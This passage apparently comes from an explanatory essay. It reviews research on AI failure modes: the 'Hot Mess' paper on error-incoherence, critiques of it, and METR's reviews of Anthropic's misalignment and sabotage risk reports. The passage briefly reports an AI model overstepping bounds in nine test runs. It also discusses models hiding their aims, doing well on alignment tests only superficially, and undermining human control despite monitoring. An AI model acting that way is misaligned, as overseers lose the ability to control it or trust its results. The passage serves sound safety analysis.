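Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but size had a mixed effect on how consistent the remaining errors were. They became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. In the bowl task, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

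When the team averaged E answers from o4-mini, this scatter, measured as variance, fell in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is practical for a science question, but not for a tank driving down a street, which cannot average 32 attempts before it acts.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If they are right, the runaway tank is a good comparison for AI failure, and theories such as Perrow's deserve more attention from AI researchers.

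But the paper makes an exception for badly chosen training objectives. Its tasks had well-defined right answers. The researchers worry that bias from a wrong objective would come to dominate in more capable models, because those models make fewer errors of other kinds. The planner that counted a house as 200 metres of road had a wrong objective, so better sensors and steering would only make it hit the house more reliably.

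### Objections to the Hot Mess paper

RobertM published the main criticism, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He objects that the measure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, yet it would come very close to its target every time. Tank D in the table likewise has the highest possible error-incoherence but stops within ten centimetres of the line.

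RobertM also disputes the results on size. He thinks consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. He gives the bowl task almost no weight because the small networks went wrong through lack of ability rather than a bad goal. And he complains that the paper practically assumes that models don't hide their aims.

A member of the paper's team accepted some of this, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured, that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for alignment. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" but keeps the suggestion about industrial accidents.

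In AISI's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine runs and stayed within bounds in 34. Its behaviour varied a good deal from run to run, but that variation doesn't measure how steadily the model worked toward its target within each of the nine, and it may have been steady in all of them.

The finding about long reasoning is better supported, but it has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain could lead to any of them. Answers reached through longer reasoning would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model gave them. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out.

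A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay that preceded the paper, thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings than how coherent it is. The commenter's reason is that a very influential system could do terrible harm without pursuing any one goal consistently. The tank comparison holds here, since a tank can also knock down walls without a consistent goal.

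The experiments therefore show that the models of 2025 became less consistent the longer they worked, but not that a more capable model would lack a steady aim during a task. AI companies are training models to keep to one aim for longer.

### Why METR judged the risk low

The strongest reassurance about current models is that their abilities are still limited. In an August 2026 report that resembles a safety case, Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and containment would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment. From these and other claims, it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

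METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

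The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

By this account, present AI systems are like a tank that is safe mainly because it is slow. Engineers might give a tank a slow gearbox as a safeguard, but nobody put the limits on today's models there for safety, and their developers are working to remove them. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

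The remaining risk is also hard to measure because, as Cotra observes, there is no settled way to test whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the argument that the models' capabilities were limited, and that argument is getting weaker. In November 2026 METR examined a different danger, that AI systems would speed up AI research, and this time Anthropic gave it extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early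 warning threshold.
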